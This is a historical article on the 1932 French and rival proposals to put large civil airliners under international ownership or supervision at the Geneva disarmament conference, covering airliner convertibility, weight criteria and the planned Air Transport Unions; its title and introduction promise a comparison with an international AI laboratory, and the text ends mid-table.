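# Proposals to internationalize civil aviation at the 1932 World Disarmament Conference, compared with plans for an international AI laboratory

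## Why a disarmament conference took up civil airlines

Proposals to internationalize civil aviation, made between the two world wars, would have transferred the ownership or operation of airlines from states and national companies to an international body. They received the most attention at the World Disarmament Conference, which opened in Geneva in February 1932. France proposed there that international bodies under the League of Nations should run large airliners, and that states should hand their heavy bombers to a League air force. Rival proposals would have abolished military aviation and put civil airlines under international control so that the airlines could not take its place. The conference adopted none of these proposals. Current plans for an artificial intelligence laboratory owned jointly by several states involve many of the same choices about what to take over, who should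 own and command it, and how to win consent.

Internationalization is a stronger measure than supervision, which leaves airlines national but has an outside authority inspect them and set rules. Politicians in the 1930s often spoke of "international control", which could mean either.

### The League, Versailles and the unfinished convention

The League of Nations was an association of states that the victors of the First World War set up after 1918. Its founding treaty, the Covenant, established an Assembly, a Council and a permanent Secretariat through which the League acted; the text appears in Coordinamento Adriatico's *Trattato di Versailles* (1919). In Article 8, members agreed that peace required reducing their armaments to the lowest point consistent with national safety. If a member went to war in breach of its obligations, Article 16 required the other members to apply sanctions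 such as cutting off trade.

Military help was less certain. *World police for world peace* (Holman, 2010) describes joint military action under the Covenant as something each member could join or decline, and adds that the League never used it. The peace talks of 1919 included some discussion of giving the League its own military arm, but nothing came of it. Advocates of a League air force later wanted to fill this gap.

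France felt the lack of a security guarantee most. It had dropped its demand to occupy the Rhineland permanently in return for a British and American promise of help against German attack. The promise lapsed when the United States Senate failed to ratify the treaties and Britain then withdrew (Davies 2004, *France and the World Disarmament Conference of 1932-34*). French governments afterwards relied on their own armed forces instead, and were unwilling to cut them without a new guarantee.

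Germany's position was the reverse. The Treaty of Versailles limited the German army to 100,000 men and banned any German military or naval air force (Article 198, reproduced in English by the French Sénat), but it did not forbid civil flying. The opening words of its disarmament clauses tied Germany's obligations to "a general limitation of the armaments of all nations" (Harvard Law School, *Versailles Treaty, Part V*). A German government could therefore argue that the other powers had to disarm too or release Germany from the restrictions. By 1932 this had become a demand for "equality of rights", meaning the same arms rules for Germany as for everybody else.

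The Geneva conference was meant to produce a general limitation of armaments. After years of work, a Preparatory Commission had finished a draft convention in 1930, with blanks where the figures should go. Davies quotes the contemporary chronicler John Wheeler-Bennett as saying that, in theory, delegates had only to fill in the levels to which each nation would reduce its army, navy and air force. This was harder than it seemed for air forces, because a count of military aeroplanes left out the civil aeroplanes that carried passengers and mail.

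### The knock-out blow

Concern about airliners depended on a theory about bombers that Holman calls the "knock-out blow". Its proponents held that the quickest way to win a war was to bomb the enemy's civilians until their morale broke and their government surrendered. They expected hundreds or thousands of bombers to attack without warning, and thought defenders could not stop them. A country such as Britain might collapse within days or weeks, with casualties perhaps in the millions. The aviation pioneer Claude Grahame-White and the journalist Harry Harper set out a version in 1916. Brigadier-General P. R. C. Groves, who had represented Britain on air questions at the League, popularized the theory in a series of articles in *The Times* in March 1922.

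The theory was a bold forecast. Groves told readers that past air raids were no guide to future ones, which meant that the rather limited damage of 1914–1918 didn't count against the theory, but also left it without much evidence. It mattered for disarmament because people who disagreed about nearly everything else accepted it. Conservatives tended to conclude that Britain needed an air force equal to the largest within striking distance, while the left preferred disarmament. Holman treats the internationalization of aviation as a third position, with supporters in both camps.

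Stanley Baldwin gave the best-known statement of the fear on 10 November 1932, nine months into the conference, when he closed a House of Commons debate for the government. He was not prime minister at the time, but he led the Conservative Party, which held most of the seats in Ramsay MacDonald's coalition. The debate was on a motion by Clement Attlee, deputy leader of the Labour Party, that Britain should support immediate, universal and substantial disarmament on the basis of equal status for all nations. The House voted it down by 402 to 44.

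According to Hansard, the official record of debates, Baldwin argued that bombers would fly at 20,000 feet or higher, so the defenders of any large town would have to search sectors of tens or hundreds of cubic miles, often in cloud. These figures were plausible, because a block of sky 20,000 feet high and only about five miles on each side contains 100 cubic miles. Baldwin concluded that "the bomber will always get through", a line that later writers quote. He said the only defence was to kill more women and children than the enemy did, and to do it faster.

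In the rest of the speech, which few people remember, Baldwin went through the remedies under discussion at Geneva and rejected them. He argued that if governments limited the size of aeroplanes, scientists would make smaller bombs of equal power. Nobody would respect a ban on bombing civilians so long as munitions areas were worth destroying and bombing was the only way to reach them. A ban on bombers or on bombing would fail under "the stern test of war", as the restraints on gas had. Baldwin said he favoured abolishing air forces if it were possible, but civil aviation would still contain "the potential bombers".

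Holman writes of Baldwin's "advocacy" of international control, and on the blog Airminded (2007) he describes it as a slender hope that saves the speech from being a mere counsel of despair. Baldwin's wording in Hansard is more guarded. He mentioned the pairing of abolition with international control as something he had seen in the newspapers, then restated it in his own terms, saying that nobody knew quite what "international control" meant and nobody had investigated it. He wanted an inquiry by the nations that had air forces and "air sense", together with Germany, and he expected it to take a long time. He seems to have endorsed investigating international control while withholding judgment on whether to adopt it.

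His government took the same position. On 17 November 1932 it proposed a thorough examination of whether effective international control was practicable, as Baldwin later reminded the Commons (Hansard, 1933). Two days before the proposal, Sir Ernest Graham-Little had asked the prime minister to assure the House that British delegates would have no authority to place British aviation under any form of international control (Hansard, 1932).

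### How disarmament raises the value of an airliner

Baldwin's remark about potential bombers describes the dilemma that recurred throughout the air negotiations. In a simple model of it, a state's capacity to bomb is *M* + *cA*, where *M* is its number of military bombers, *A* is its number of large airliners, and *c* is a converted airliner's bombing capacity as a fraction of a military bomber's.

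In an invented example, two states have 1,000 bombers each, the first has 200 airliners and the second has 50, and *c* is one half. The first state has the equivalent of 1,100 bombers and the second 1,025, a lead of about 7 percent. If both cut their forces to 500 bombers, the lead rises to about 14 percent. If both abolish their bombers, the first state has the equivalent of 100 and the second 25, a lead of four to one. If they have abolished their fighters too, neither has much left to intercept the other's aircraft.

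That last ratio does not depend on *c*. Even if a converted airliner is worth only a tenth of a bomber, the state with more airliners still leads by four to one, although it can do much less damage than it could with the same number of bombers. Evidence that airliners would make poor bombers therefore weakens the case for acting on airlines only if it shows that the damage would be too small to matter. The model also assumes that all airliners convert equally well, which was disputed at Geneva.

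By 1922 Groves had seen that disbanding air forces would leave Britain open to a knock-out blow from makeshift bombers, because British airlines were few and weak beside their Continental rivals. At that time he wanted the government to subsidize British civil aviation in peacetime so that it could supply a huge bomber fleet in war. The fact that civil aircraft could be used as bombers could thus support the case for either a larger national airline or an international one, but every government that followed Groves's advice would have given its neighbours more reason to worry.

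France was most concerned about Germany, whose *M* was already zero by treaty. Each cut in French bombers would narrow Germany's disadvantage, and abolishing bombers entirely would leave airliners as the only measure of strength. France also had other reasons for suspicion. The German army promoted civil aviation in many ways until 1932, according to *Zulassung und Kennzeichnung der deutschen Zivilflugzeuge 1914-1934* (Vocke 1981), a study of German aircraft registration. The army trusted Ernst Brandenburg, the retired major who ran the Transport Ministry's aviation department. Davies notes that French military intelligence also knew Germany was having pilots trained in the Soviet Union. This explains why French planners counted German airliners, though it does not prove that the airlines were a reserve bomber force.

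### What the Allies had already tried, 1919 to 1926

Existing air law offered little help. A sub-commission of the Paris Peace Conference had drawn up a convention on air navigation, reprinted in the U.S. Senate's *International Air Navigation* (1919), but it regulated flights across borders, not the ownership of airlines. The convention's first article recognizes that every power has "complete and exclusive sovereignty" over the air above its territory (International Commission of Air Navigation, *Convention concerning regulation of air navigation*, 1919). Members allowed one another's aircraft innocent passage in peacetime, but each could close areas for military reasons (copy held by the Czech Chamber of Deputies).

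Germany had not joined by 1926. The British air minister, Sir Samuel Hoare, said that Germany objected to the terms for aircraft of non-member states and to the votes that the Allied powers held on the governing commission (Hansard, 1926). The articles on both points were being amended at the time.

Inside Germany the Allies went much further, and their experience is the closest thing to a trial of civil aviation control before 1932. The civil fleet they began with came mostly from the military. Vocke's table lists 135 aircraft that Allied inspectors had approved by March 1921, and 122 of them had been military. This shows how easily warplanes could enter civil service. It is weaker evidence about the opposite change, because removing a biplane's guns is different from fitting bomb racks to an airliner.

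The Allies also stopped Germany from building new aircraft. In May 1921 they threatened to occupy the whole Ruhr district unless Germany accepted, among other demands, a longer ban on building aircraft and whatever definition of "civil" and "military" the Allies might later choose. Germany accepted, and in June it passed a law that banned building and importing aircraft indefinitely.

Meanwhile, German firms had kept building aircraft in defiance of the ban. By February 1922 the inspectors had counted 190 built since January 1920, including some still unfinished. About 100 were Junkers F 13s, a small cabin airliner. The Allies settled for a quarter of the disputed aircraft, then had trouble collecting them because many of the F 13s had already gone abroad. Much of the industry had moved abroad too. The German government offered firms money to open foreign branches, and Junkers went to Russia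 and Sweden, Dornier to Switzerland and Italy, and Rohrbach to Denmark.

When the building ban ended on 5 May 1922, limits on performance replaced it. The Evening Post's *German Aircraft* (1922) reported that Britain and France had agreed maximum figures for weight, dimensions, speed and engine power, above which an aircraft would count as military and Germany would have to destroy it. A July report in Papers Past, New Zealand's newspaper archive, cited the French under-secretary for air, Laurent-Eynac, on some of the limits, which included a speed of 170 kilometres an hour, an altitude of 4,000 metres, and restrictions on fuel and cargo. He described the rules as a precaution against aeroplanes that Germany could convert to military use. The Allies were therefore restricting convertible aircraft ten years before the Geneva conference, so Baldwin's claim that nobody had studied the subject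 is true of international control but not of control in general.

People were as contentious as machines. In April 1926, according to Papers Past's *An Air-Service Question*, Germany was pressing the Allies to let former air force officers work in commercial aviation. An agreement followed in Paris in May, which the League of Nations (1926) printed in its Treaty Series, and under it Germany repealed the building restrictions of 1921 to 1923. New German decrees in July took a different approach:

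- They prohibited armour and any fittings for guns, bombs or bombsights, and banned pilotless aircraft outright.
- Anyone who wanted to build or import a type with the performance of a modern fighter needed the Transport Ministry's consent.
- They outlawed military flight training, and required manufacturers and flying instructors to keep lists of aircraft, engines and pupils.

The decrees on construction set no upper limit on the size of a transport aeroplane. German firms needed a permit to build a small, fast aeroplane of the kind that might intercept bombers, but they could freely build large unarmed airliners, the type that worried delegates in 1932.

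The German case raises doubts about later schemes. The Allies had won the war, had inspectors in Germany and could threaten to occupy territory, and they still could not enforce the early ban. But those rules applied only to Germany, which resented them. Supporters of a general scheme could reply that Germans would have less reason to evade rules that also bound the French and British.

### Air power for the League

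The idea of giving the League some air power developed separately. Groves suggested a version at the first League Assembly in 1920, without success. Lord Robert Cecil, a British Conservative who had helped to create the League, made another proposal in 1922, while representing South Africa there. Members would guarantee one another's defence and set aside considerable numbers of aeroplanes for use against any state that attempted a sudden air attack. The aircraft would remain national. Groves wrote in *The Times* that this was the most promising suggestion any League member had yet made.

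The Draft Treaty of Mutual Assistance in 1923 and the Geneva Protocol in 1924, two broader attempts to strengthen the League, then failed, and interest in an international air force grew. In 1927 Philip Noel Baker, a professor of international relations in London, proposed keeping Cecil's national contingents but adding skeleton bases and depots from which foreign air units could support a threatened country. The psychologist William McDougall went further the same year. He assumed that nations would disband their own air forces, and argued that a fairly small international force at a few well-chosen centres could then enforce an international court's decisions, because nobody would be able to resist it.

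McDougall's conclusion that an international air force could be small depends heavily on his premise that it would be the only one. But a state with airliners that could be converted to military use would still have the beginnings of a second air force. This weakness explains why, as Holman observes, plans for military aviation by the 1930s almost always came with plans for civil aviation.

David Davies, a former Liberal MP who became the most persistent British campaigner for an international police force, advised in *The Problem of the Twentieth Century* (1930) that such a force should not at first rely on air power alone. Within a few years, his own organization was writing almost entirely about air power. *Technological Internationalism* (Zaidi, 2021) places these proposals in a longer history of attempts to keep the peace with the same technologies that threatened it. Zaidi's chapter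 *Controlling Scientific War* (2021) connects their appeal to empire, where aircraft had apparently policed vast territories cheaply and effectively.

In the months before the conference, France gave little sign that it would take up any of this. In a memorandum of July 1931, it declared that French armaments were already at the lowest point consistent with national security, and that further cuts would require new commitments from Britain and the United States. Then, before the general debate at Geneva had started, the war minister André Tardieu proposed a plan that combined the two lines of thought, with international operation of large airliners and a League military force.

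## Deciding which aircraft were dangerous

The French proposals of 5 February 1932, usually called the Tardieu plan, restricted only civil aircraft "capable of military use". Applying them would have required a way to tell these aircraft from harmless ones. The difficulty was convertibility, or how easily a state could turn a civil aircraft into a bomber. Almost any aircraft that can carry passengers can carry the same weight in bombs, so delegates were looking for a cut-off point on a scale. They disagreed about which scale to use and where the cut-off should be.

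### A limit of x tons

France proposed to classify aircraft by unladen weight, their weight when empty. Under the text in the League of Nations' *Conference Documents* (1932), governments would forbid their citizens to build or use aeroplanes heavier than *x* tons unladen. Only an international air service under the League, and some colonial lines with the League's approval, could use heavier ones. Seaplanes would have their own limit, and airships a limit on volume. The plan left experts to set all these figures, along with two further weight limits for military aircraft.

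If *x* was low, the rule would cover air taxis and company aeroplanes as well as airlines, while a high *x* would leave medium-sized airliners under national control. Leaving *x* blank probably helped France to present the principle in February, since no government could yet tell which of its aircraft it would lose.

By April the French delegation was less sure that a weight limit would be enough. In the League of Nations' *Memorandum Relating to the French Delegation's Proposals* (1932), it argued that placing weapons on a civil aircraft was sufficient to make it a military one. It conceded in a footnote that a weight limit might not prevent military use by itself, and that a limit on engine power might have to be added. If arming an aircraft is all that conversion takes, small aircraft can be converted as easily as large ones, and a weight limit only caps the damage that each one can do.

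### Weight, power, wings and fittings

The technical questions went to the conference's Air Commission, whose minutes in the League of Nations' *Records of the Conference for the Reduction and Limitation of Armaments* (1936) run from 27 February to 24 June 1932. The Commission agreed that the danger from a single aircraft depended on its useful load and its ability to reach the target. Useful load meant everything the aircraft could carry, including crew and fuel. It is hard to regulate directly because it depends on the engine, the wings and how much risk the pilot will accept. The Commission therefore considered three proxies that an inspector might measure: unladen weight, horsepower and wing area.

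The delegates all accepted weight as an essential criterion for aeroplanes and agreed unanimously on a provisional definition of it. The definition counted the complete aircraft with its engines but not crew, fuel, oil, cooling liquids or military equipment. A bomber and an airliner with the same airframe would have about the same official weight, which suits a rule about convertible aircraft. The definition also left out supplementary fuel tanks, so an owner could extend an aircraft's range without changing its official weight.

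Weight is easy to check, and hard for an owner to change once the aircraft exists. It can still be a poor guide to useful load. The League of Nations' *Collection of Replies to the Questionnaires* (1932), a set of government answers about civil flying, lists the larger British commercial aircraft by lettered type, and the League of Nations' *Addendum to the Collection of Replies to the Questionnaires* (1932) does the same for Australia. Four of these types, converted here from pounds, show the problem:

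| Type | Unladen weight | Engine power | Useful load |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australian I | 1,490 kg | 450 hp | 1,510 kg |
| Australian K | 1,810 kg | 330 hp | 730 kg |
| British J | 3,300 kg | 920 hp | 1,240 kg |
| British O | 2,860 kg | 645 hp | 1,780 kg |

A weight limit of 1,600 kg would have restricted Australian type K but not type I, which carried twice as much. A second limit on engine power could have restricted type I too, because it had the stronger engine. But that would not have helped with British types J and O, because type J was heavier and more powerful than type O yet carried 30 percent less.

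Italy wanted to judge aircraft by their ratio of horsepower to wing area. A fighter has a powerful engine and small wings, while an aircraft built to lift loads has large wings for its power. The idea was sensible, but it required an agreed measure of horsepower. The Italian delegation proposed separate constants for six kinds of engine, a correction for superchargers, and an adjustment for aluminium and magnesium alloys so that a change of metal would not distort the result. Manufacturers could also change the ratio later by fitting a different engine.

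Germany suggested classifying aircraft by their military features instead. An aircraft would count as military if it had military markings or weapon installations, was built for the armed forces, had a military crew under orders, or was owned or requisitioned by an armed force. This test would reliably identify a finished bomber, but it would miss an airliner until somebody fitted bomb racks or requisitioned it, and by then other states might have little chance to respond. The 1926 German ban on bomb fittings had a similar weakness.

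Eighteen delegations, including those of France, Britain, the United States and Japan, thought weight alone was adequate for practical comparison. They argued that owners could easily modify horsepower and wing area, that nobody could define horsepower satisfactorily, and that the extra limits might hold back sound design. Twenty-one delegations, including those of Germany, Italy and the Soviet Union, wanted to use weight, horsepower and wing area together. They pointed out that useful load could vary considerably at the same unladen weight, and some added that three imperfect measures would be more reliable than one.

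The table suggests that each group was right about the other's proposal. The split also looks political, since most of the leading air powers were on one side and the states without air forces were on the other, although Belgium and Greece voted with Germany. France had itself suggested in April that engine power might be needed. That suggestion concerned a ban on civil aircraft, while the June report dealt with military ones, so the two positions do not strictly contradict each other.

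### Asking which aircraft were offensive

The Air Commission was working on a different question from the French plan's. On 22 April the General Commission, the conference's main negotiating body, had asked it which air armaments were the most specifically offensive, the most effective against national defence and the most threatening to civilians. The General Commission hoped states could agree to give up those weapons first.

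Germany answered that all military aviation belonged in all three categories. According to *Air Armaments* (1932), a report from Geneva in the Wanganui Chronicle, the German delegate cited the Treaty of Versailles, which had abolished German military aviation because of its aggressive nature. The Commission rejected the German motion by 22 votes to 7. Austria, Bulgaria, China, Hungary, Turkey and the Soviet Union voted with Germany. Austria, Bulgaria and Hungary were also under peace treaties that denied them air forces. They argued that every military aircraft was offensive to a country with no fighters or anti-aircraft guns.

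This was a reasonable argument, but acting on it would have abolished the French air force while leaving the German airline Luft Hansa as it was. The Persian delegation supported abolishing military aviation only if an international statute regulated civil aviation, and it declined to judge abolition while that regulation was undecided. The Commission did not want to consider the control of civil aviation yet. It agreed only that civil aircraft could serve military ends "in varying degrees" if a state incorporated them into its forces.

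Several delegations objected even to this mild statement. Hungary maintained that a country without military aircraft could not incorporate civil ones into its armed forces, and Bulgaria argued that such a country would have no trained personnel to use them. The Soviet delegation saw no need to mention civil aircraft. Bulgaria's point had some force, because an airline pilot does not necessarily know how to aim bombs or fly in formation under fire. But a state could train crews in secret, as Germany was doing in the Soviet Union.

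In response to a French questionnaire, the Commission estimated the useful load an aircraft would need to attack each kind of target. Attacking troops in the open required between 1,200 and 3,000 kg, depending on circumstances. Attacking an air base required at least 3,000 kg, and seriously damaging permanent fortifications required 5,000 to 6,000 kg. The Commission set no minimum for cities. Gas and incendiary bombs could be small, and a city is hard to miss, so any aircraft with enough range that could carry any load beyond its pilot might be effective.

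These estimates imply that a weight limit would have protected fortresses better than towns, although fear of attacks on towns was the main reason for having one. The Netherlands added that an attacker could divide the load among more, smaller aeroplanes. The Commission also noted legitimate uses for large machines. Aircraft for communication with overseas territories needed a useful load of four or five tons, and troop carriers for keeping order there needed three to six. Twelve delegations voted against including the estimates in the report, and even those in favour did not treat the figures as binding.

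Belgium, Mexico, the Netherlands, Portugal, Spain, Sweden and Switzerland looked for numerical limits by comparing a large number of aeroplanes then in use. They concluded that nearly all machines above 1,500 to 1,600 kg unladen had the three offensive characteristics, with 300 to 400 kg more allowed for seaplanes. They thought no aeroplane had them if it was below 600 kg, 200 horsepower and 25 square metres of wing. They found no simple rule for aeroplanes in between. Switzerland preferred an upper figure of 1,200 kg, and China was inclined to agree. Italy would have counted every aeroplane with two or more seats as offensive, except for light trainers.

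The French delegation, by contrast, concluded from the same discussions that no clear technical line separated defensive from offensive aircraft, because many machines that threatened civilians were also indispensable for defence. It therefore proposed putting the middle group of military aircraft at the League's disposal instead of banning them.

The Commission reported on 8 June without naming any class of aircraft as offensive. In October the Spanish diplomat Salvador de Madariaga (1932), in *Report Submitted to the Bureau on the Question of Air Forces*, confirmed that the Commission had not agreed on the question, though he thought its detailed proposals could be a basis for discussion. In December Britain was still avoiding naming a figure. When asked in the Commons whether the government would support 1,600 kg or Italy's 650 kg threshold for single-seaters, the Foreign Office minister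 Anthony Eden replied that it wanted the lowest limit on which general agreement was possible (Hansard, 1932).

### How many aircraft a limit would cover

The questionnaire answers allow a rough estimate of what an international body would have had to take over. The United States sorted 7,305 licensed aeroplanes by type and capacity. Of these, 885 were closed-cabin landplanes with at least five seats and 103 were closed-cabin seaplanes or amphibians with at least four, together about 13.5 percent of the total. Most of the rest were small open-cockpit machines.

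The number of seats is only a rough guide to weight. In the British list, one four-seat type weighed about 1,000 kg empty and another weighed 3,300 kg. Still, the American figures suggest that a rule aimed at airlines would not have covered many of the larger machines. In a separate American count by owner, transport companies had only 561 aeroplanes. Even if all of these were large cabin machines, more than 400 other large cabin machines belonged to other owners, such as dealers, flying services, manufacturers or private individuals.

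A single weight limit would have placed very different shares of countries' commercial fleets under international ownership. Britain is the best test case because it reported unladen weights for all 48 of its commercial aircraft that carried four or more people. A limit of 1,600 kg would have covered 40 of them. In Australia, where many services used light single-engined machines, it would have covered 16 of the 46 aircraft whose weights are known. Lowering the limit to the Swiss figure of 1,200 kg would have added two British aircraft and seven Australian ones.

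These replies do not cover the German fleet, which worried France most. Germany said it was willing to supply the particulars but had not yet rearranged its records to fit a questionnaire that was still a draft. It did report approximate traffic figures for 1931 of 10.4 million kilometres flown and 99,000 passengers carried. British regular services flew 850,744 miles, or about 1.4 million kilometres. (The British reply elsewhere gives 141,790,000 kilometres, which must be an error, since it is about 100 times that distance.) German airlines thus flew between seven and eight times as far as British ones. This indicates experience and trained crews, but not the number or size of the aircraft.

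France did not send details of its fleet for the collection either. It reported 245 privately owned touring aeroplanes and about 200 in clubs. It also reported 2,578 kilometres of air routes equipped for night flying, compared with 1,600 kilometres within Germany. French subsidies encouraged some of the features that worried the Air Commission. The government paid airlines partly according to the useful tonnage they carried and the speed they achieved, and buyers of touring aircraft received a bonus for horsepower. These were ordinary ways to reward better transport, which shows why civil progress was difficult to separate from military potential.

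The normal commercial loads of all 48 British aircraft add up to about 60 tonnes, which is roughly what they could have dropped in a single trip if every aircraft was serviceable and within range. Many were not within range, because Britain's only regular airline also flew to India and South Africa. German airships and aeroplanes dropped very roughly 300 tonnes of bombs on Britain during the First World War and killed about 1,400 people. An attack with 60 tonnes would have been terrible, and gas might have made it much worse, but it would still have fallen far short of the knock-out blow.

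### How converted airliners performed

The Junkers Ju 52 is the best evidence that the danger was real. Its three-engined version first flew in early 1932, while delegates were meeting in Geneva, and Luft Hansa adopted it as a standard airliner. It weighed more than five tonnes empty, over three times the limit that the seven delegations had suggested. From 1934 Junkers built a bomber version for Germany's still-secret air force. The bomber carried up to about 1,500 kg of bombs and had one gun position on top of the fuselage and another in a retractable tub underneath.

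The Ju 52 was a usable bomber by the standards of the time. The Handley Page Heyford, a purpose-built heavy bomber that entered British service in 1933, carried a similar maximum load and was slower, at about 230 kilometres an hour compared with roughly 275 for the Ju 52. Ju 52s gave Germany a bomber force and a way to train its crews while it developed better aircraft. In 1936 they flew General Franco's troops from Morocco to Spain, then began bombing there. In April 1937 they dropped a large share of the bombs that fell on Guernica. Estimates of the dead there range from about 150 to more than 1,600.

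The Ju 52 also shows how quickly an airliner could lose its value as a bomber. When modern Soviet fighters reached Spain in the autumn of 1936, the slow Ju 52s became vulnerable by day and increasingly attacked at night. The Heinkel He 111, which began to replace them in 1937, was about 100 kilometres an hour faster. By then a converted airliner of the Ju 52's generation was a poor substitute for a new bomber against any country with a competent fighter force.

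Converting an airliner into a bomber usually took more than the French memorandum implied. A proper bomber needed racks or magazines, release gear, a bombsight, guns with openings to fire through, and a crew trained to use it all. Most of the Ju 52s that served as bombers came from the factory with this equipment and had never been airliners. But cruder methods could work against a weakly defended city. Over Warsaw in September 1939, crews of Ju 52 transports pushed incendiary bombs out by hand. This fits the Air Commission's judgment that almost any aircraft could threaten a town.

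Later conversions had mixed results. The Focke-Wulf Fw 200, a German airliner of 1937, became a long-range patrol bomber and sank a good deal of Allied shipping in 1940 and 1941. But its civil airframe was too weak for the work, and several of the aircraft broke apart on landing. In June 1940 the French navy bombed Berlin with a converted Farman mailplane, an impressive flight that did little damage.

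German designers planned military and passenger versions of the He 111 and the Junkers Ju 86 together from the start, and the passenger He 111 helped to disguise a bomber programme. Counting airliners would have given little warning of this, because the important preparations took place in design offices and factories. The French plan's ban on national construction of heavy civil aircraft was arguably more relevant to the German case than the transfer of existing fleets. But the international service would have kept ordering large aircraft from its member states' industries, so the skills and factories would have remained.

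The fear seems to have been reasonable for a state rearming from nothing, but exaggerated as a forecast of what existing airlines could do in a general war. However, the later record comes from a Europe that had rearmed, where airliners had to face fighters and compete with new bombers. The plans of 1932 were for a Europe that had given up some or all of its military aircraft. The Spanish experience suggests that a converted airliner's value relative to a bomber, the *c* of the earlier model, depends heavily on the defences. If states had abolished their fighters as well as their bombers, a Ju 52 flying at 275 kilometres an hour would have been much less vulnerable.

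## Choosing between supervised national airlines and an international owner

Governments could use a weight limit to identify which civil aircraft to worry about, but they still had to decide what to do with them. Delegates at Geneva had four measures to choose from, ranging from weakest to strongest. Governments could publish information about their airlines, accept common rules for them, let outside inspectors check that the airlines followed the rules, or hand their large aircraft to an international owner.

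### Publicity, rules and inspection

Publicity meant that every state would regularly report its civil aircraft, pilots and spending, so that its neighbours would notice a suspicious increase. But governments were slow to share even ordinary business information. When the League asked them about airline finances, the replies took from February to November 1933 to come in, according to *Economics of Air Transport in Europe* (1935) by Henri Bouché, who edited the magazine *L'Aéronautique* and was studying the subject for a League committee. All the governments answered, but Germany gave only an approximate figure for subsidies, and Britain did not separate its airline's receipts in Europe from those on its long-distance routes. Several countries did not distinguish civil from military spending on airfields and beacons. Governments would presumably have been more guarded about military equipment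 such as bomb racks.

A sub-committee of the Air Commission drafted rules for national airlines between March and July 1932. In de Madariaga's summary, governments would make commitments about material, personnel, subsidies and publicity. Similarly, Article 28 of the 1930 draft convention would have barred governments from prescribing military features for civil aircraft, making airlines employ military-trained staff, or subsidizing lines that existed mainly for military purposes. The sub-committee's rules went further, but they were only the first of three planned parts. The second, on supervision, and the third, on an international regime for some aircraft, were unfinished when the first phase of the conference ended.

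Rules of this kind would have been hard to enforce. Bouché found that some governments ordered aircraft and passed them to airlines on hire purchase, recovering only a third or a quarter of the cost. Others offered loans at very low interest or paid lump sums for carrying mail. An inspector would have had to decide which of these arrangements were subsidies and which subsidies served a military purpose. Staffing raised the same problem. Bouché warned that Luft Hansa might be receiving indirect support, such as payment for training more staff than it needed. Surplus pilots could be a military reserve, but Bouché also explained that airlines did not like to dismiss good pilots during a depression.

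Britain favoured supervision. In June 1935 the Labour MP Tom Williams asked whether the government had ever proposed to internationalize civil aviation. Eden replied that the government had repeatedly proposed that a Permanent Disarmament Commission should study "effective supervision" of civil aviation to prevent military misuse. When Williams pressed him, Eden said the proposals concerned "supervision or international control", not internationalization (Hansard (1935)).

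"Effective supervision" was therefore mainly a goal, and Britain left the commission to work out how to make sure that no state used its airlines for war. Inspectors would probably have needed access to airports, factories and pilots' records. Even with that access, they could only have reported a violation, and the offending state would already have had the aircraft, crews and workshops. By April 1936 the British air minister saw no chance of progress for the time being even on supervision, Sir Philip Sassoon told the Commons (Hansard (1936)).

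The General Commission had tried to combine the measures in a resolution of 23 July 1932. All civil aircraft would be subject to regulation and full publicity. Those above agreed limits would also come under an "international regime" that effectively prevented misuse, except in regions where such a regime was unsuitable. Supporters of either inspection or international ownership could vote for this wording.

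France argued that only international ownership would be a real obstacle to military use of civil aircraft without holding back technical progress. If airlines stayed national, the surest way to keep them harmless was to limit the size and power of their aircraft. Large aircraft that no state owned could become as big and as numerous as passengers required, and air forces would not have to keep pace with neighbouring countries' airlines. This seems to be the best argument for ownership over supervision, but it assumes that a state cannot take control of aircraft it does not own.

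### The International Air Transport Unions

The Tardieu plan dealt with civil aviation in six short clauses (League of Nations, *Proposals of the French Delegation*, 1932). The French delegation expanded them into the outline of an organization in its memorandum of 14 April 1932 (Conf. D. 115). It offered the outline as a basis for discussion rather than a finished scheme, but said that all the difficulties could "easily be surmounted".

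The organization had two levels. International Air Transport Unions would own the large aircraft and decide which routes to serve, and international operating companies would fly those routes under concessions from the Unions. France preferred a single worldwide Union but accepted that there might be several, as long as each included all the countries in a large part of the world. All of Europe had to belong to the same Union, which was sensible because two Unions in Europe might have become the air transport arms of two alliances.

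Each Union would have three organs. The Assembly, with representatives of all member states, would make the final decisions, particularly on opening, changing and closing air routes. The Council would study possible routes, prepare the Assembly's decisions and grant concessions to operating companies. The Managing Committee would carry out the decisions and supervise the companies.

A proposal for a new line from Paris to Warsaw, for example, would have started in the Council, joined for the purpose by representatives of every country on the route. The Council would have settled the route and timetable directly with those countries. If the normal route crossed a prohibited military area, the state concerned would have had to try to offer a passage nearby. Once the Assembly approved the proposal, the Council would have granted the concession.

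This procedure would have helped with a problem airlines already had. The League of Nations' *Minutes of the First Session* (1930) record a meeting of the air transport committee that Bouché later worked for. The Dutch member, E. T. de Veer, complained there that airlines depended entirely on the goodwill of the states they crossed. A state could let one company fly over its territory and refuse another, or protect its own airline by making foreign ones hand over their passengers at the frontier. By 1933 the average European air service crossed three countries, according to Bouché, so a single refusal could ruin a route.

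The Unions would also have done work that normally belonged to governments. They would have registered their own aircraft, certified them as airworthy and licensed their crews, though they could have left the tests to national offices.

The French memorandum is not quite consistent about ownership. It says that only the Unions may own large transport aircraft, but it also allows them to transfer ownership to the operating companies. Those companies were supposed to be international too, but France had not decided their legal status. If one state's citizens could have gained control of an operating company, the transfer would have removed much of the protection that Union ownership was meant to provide.

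France had tightened its position on colonial lines since February. The Tardieu plan had exempted lines that states ran to their own colonies, which was a large loophole for a country with an empire as big as France's. Under the April version, the Union would establish such lines at a member's request and an international company would fly them. If a line lost money, the country that had requested it would cover the loss. The memorandum also barred countries from using these lines to rebuild an air fleet fit for war.

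### Money, factories and crews

Each state would have bought the large aircraft on its territory, by whatever procedure it liked, and handed them to the Union. Their value would have counted towards the state's entrance payment. In a hypothetical case, a state that owed 60 million francs and contributed aircraft worth 80 million could have claimed 20 million back. After that, members would have paid annual subsidies to cover administration, air lines and new equipment.

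Operating companies would have selected new aircraft, but the Union would have divided the orders and heavy repairs "equitably" among member states. It would have taken account of each country's industrial capacity, and France suggested that it could divide the work according to countries' contributions to the Union. Countries could have exchanged orders, and the Union would have shared out any that a country turned down.

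Bouché's figures for 1932 show how much depended on the choice of basis. The table's first column gives each country's share of direct airline subsidies in Europe and the Mediterranean. The second gives the share of the airline fleet built by its manufacturers or under licence from them, and the third gives the percentage of its airlines' revenue that came from customers.

| Country | Share of subsidies | Share of fleet by manufacturer | Revenue from customers |
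|---|---|---|---|
| France | 30% | 27% | 20% |
| Italy | 23% | 6% | 6% |
| Germany | 21% | 38% | 30% |
| Britain | 4% | 4% | 64% |
| Netherlands | 2% | 23% | 59% |

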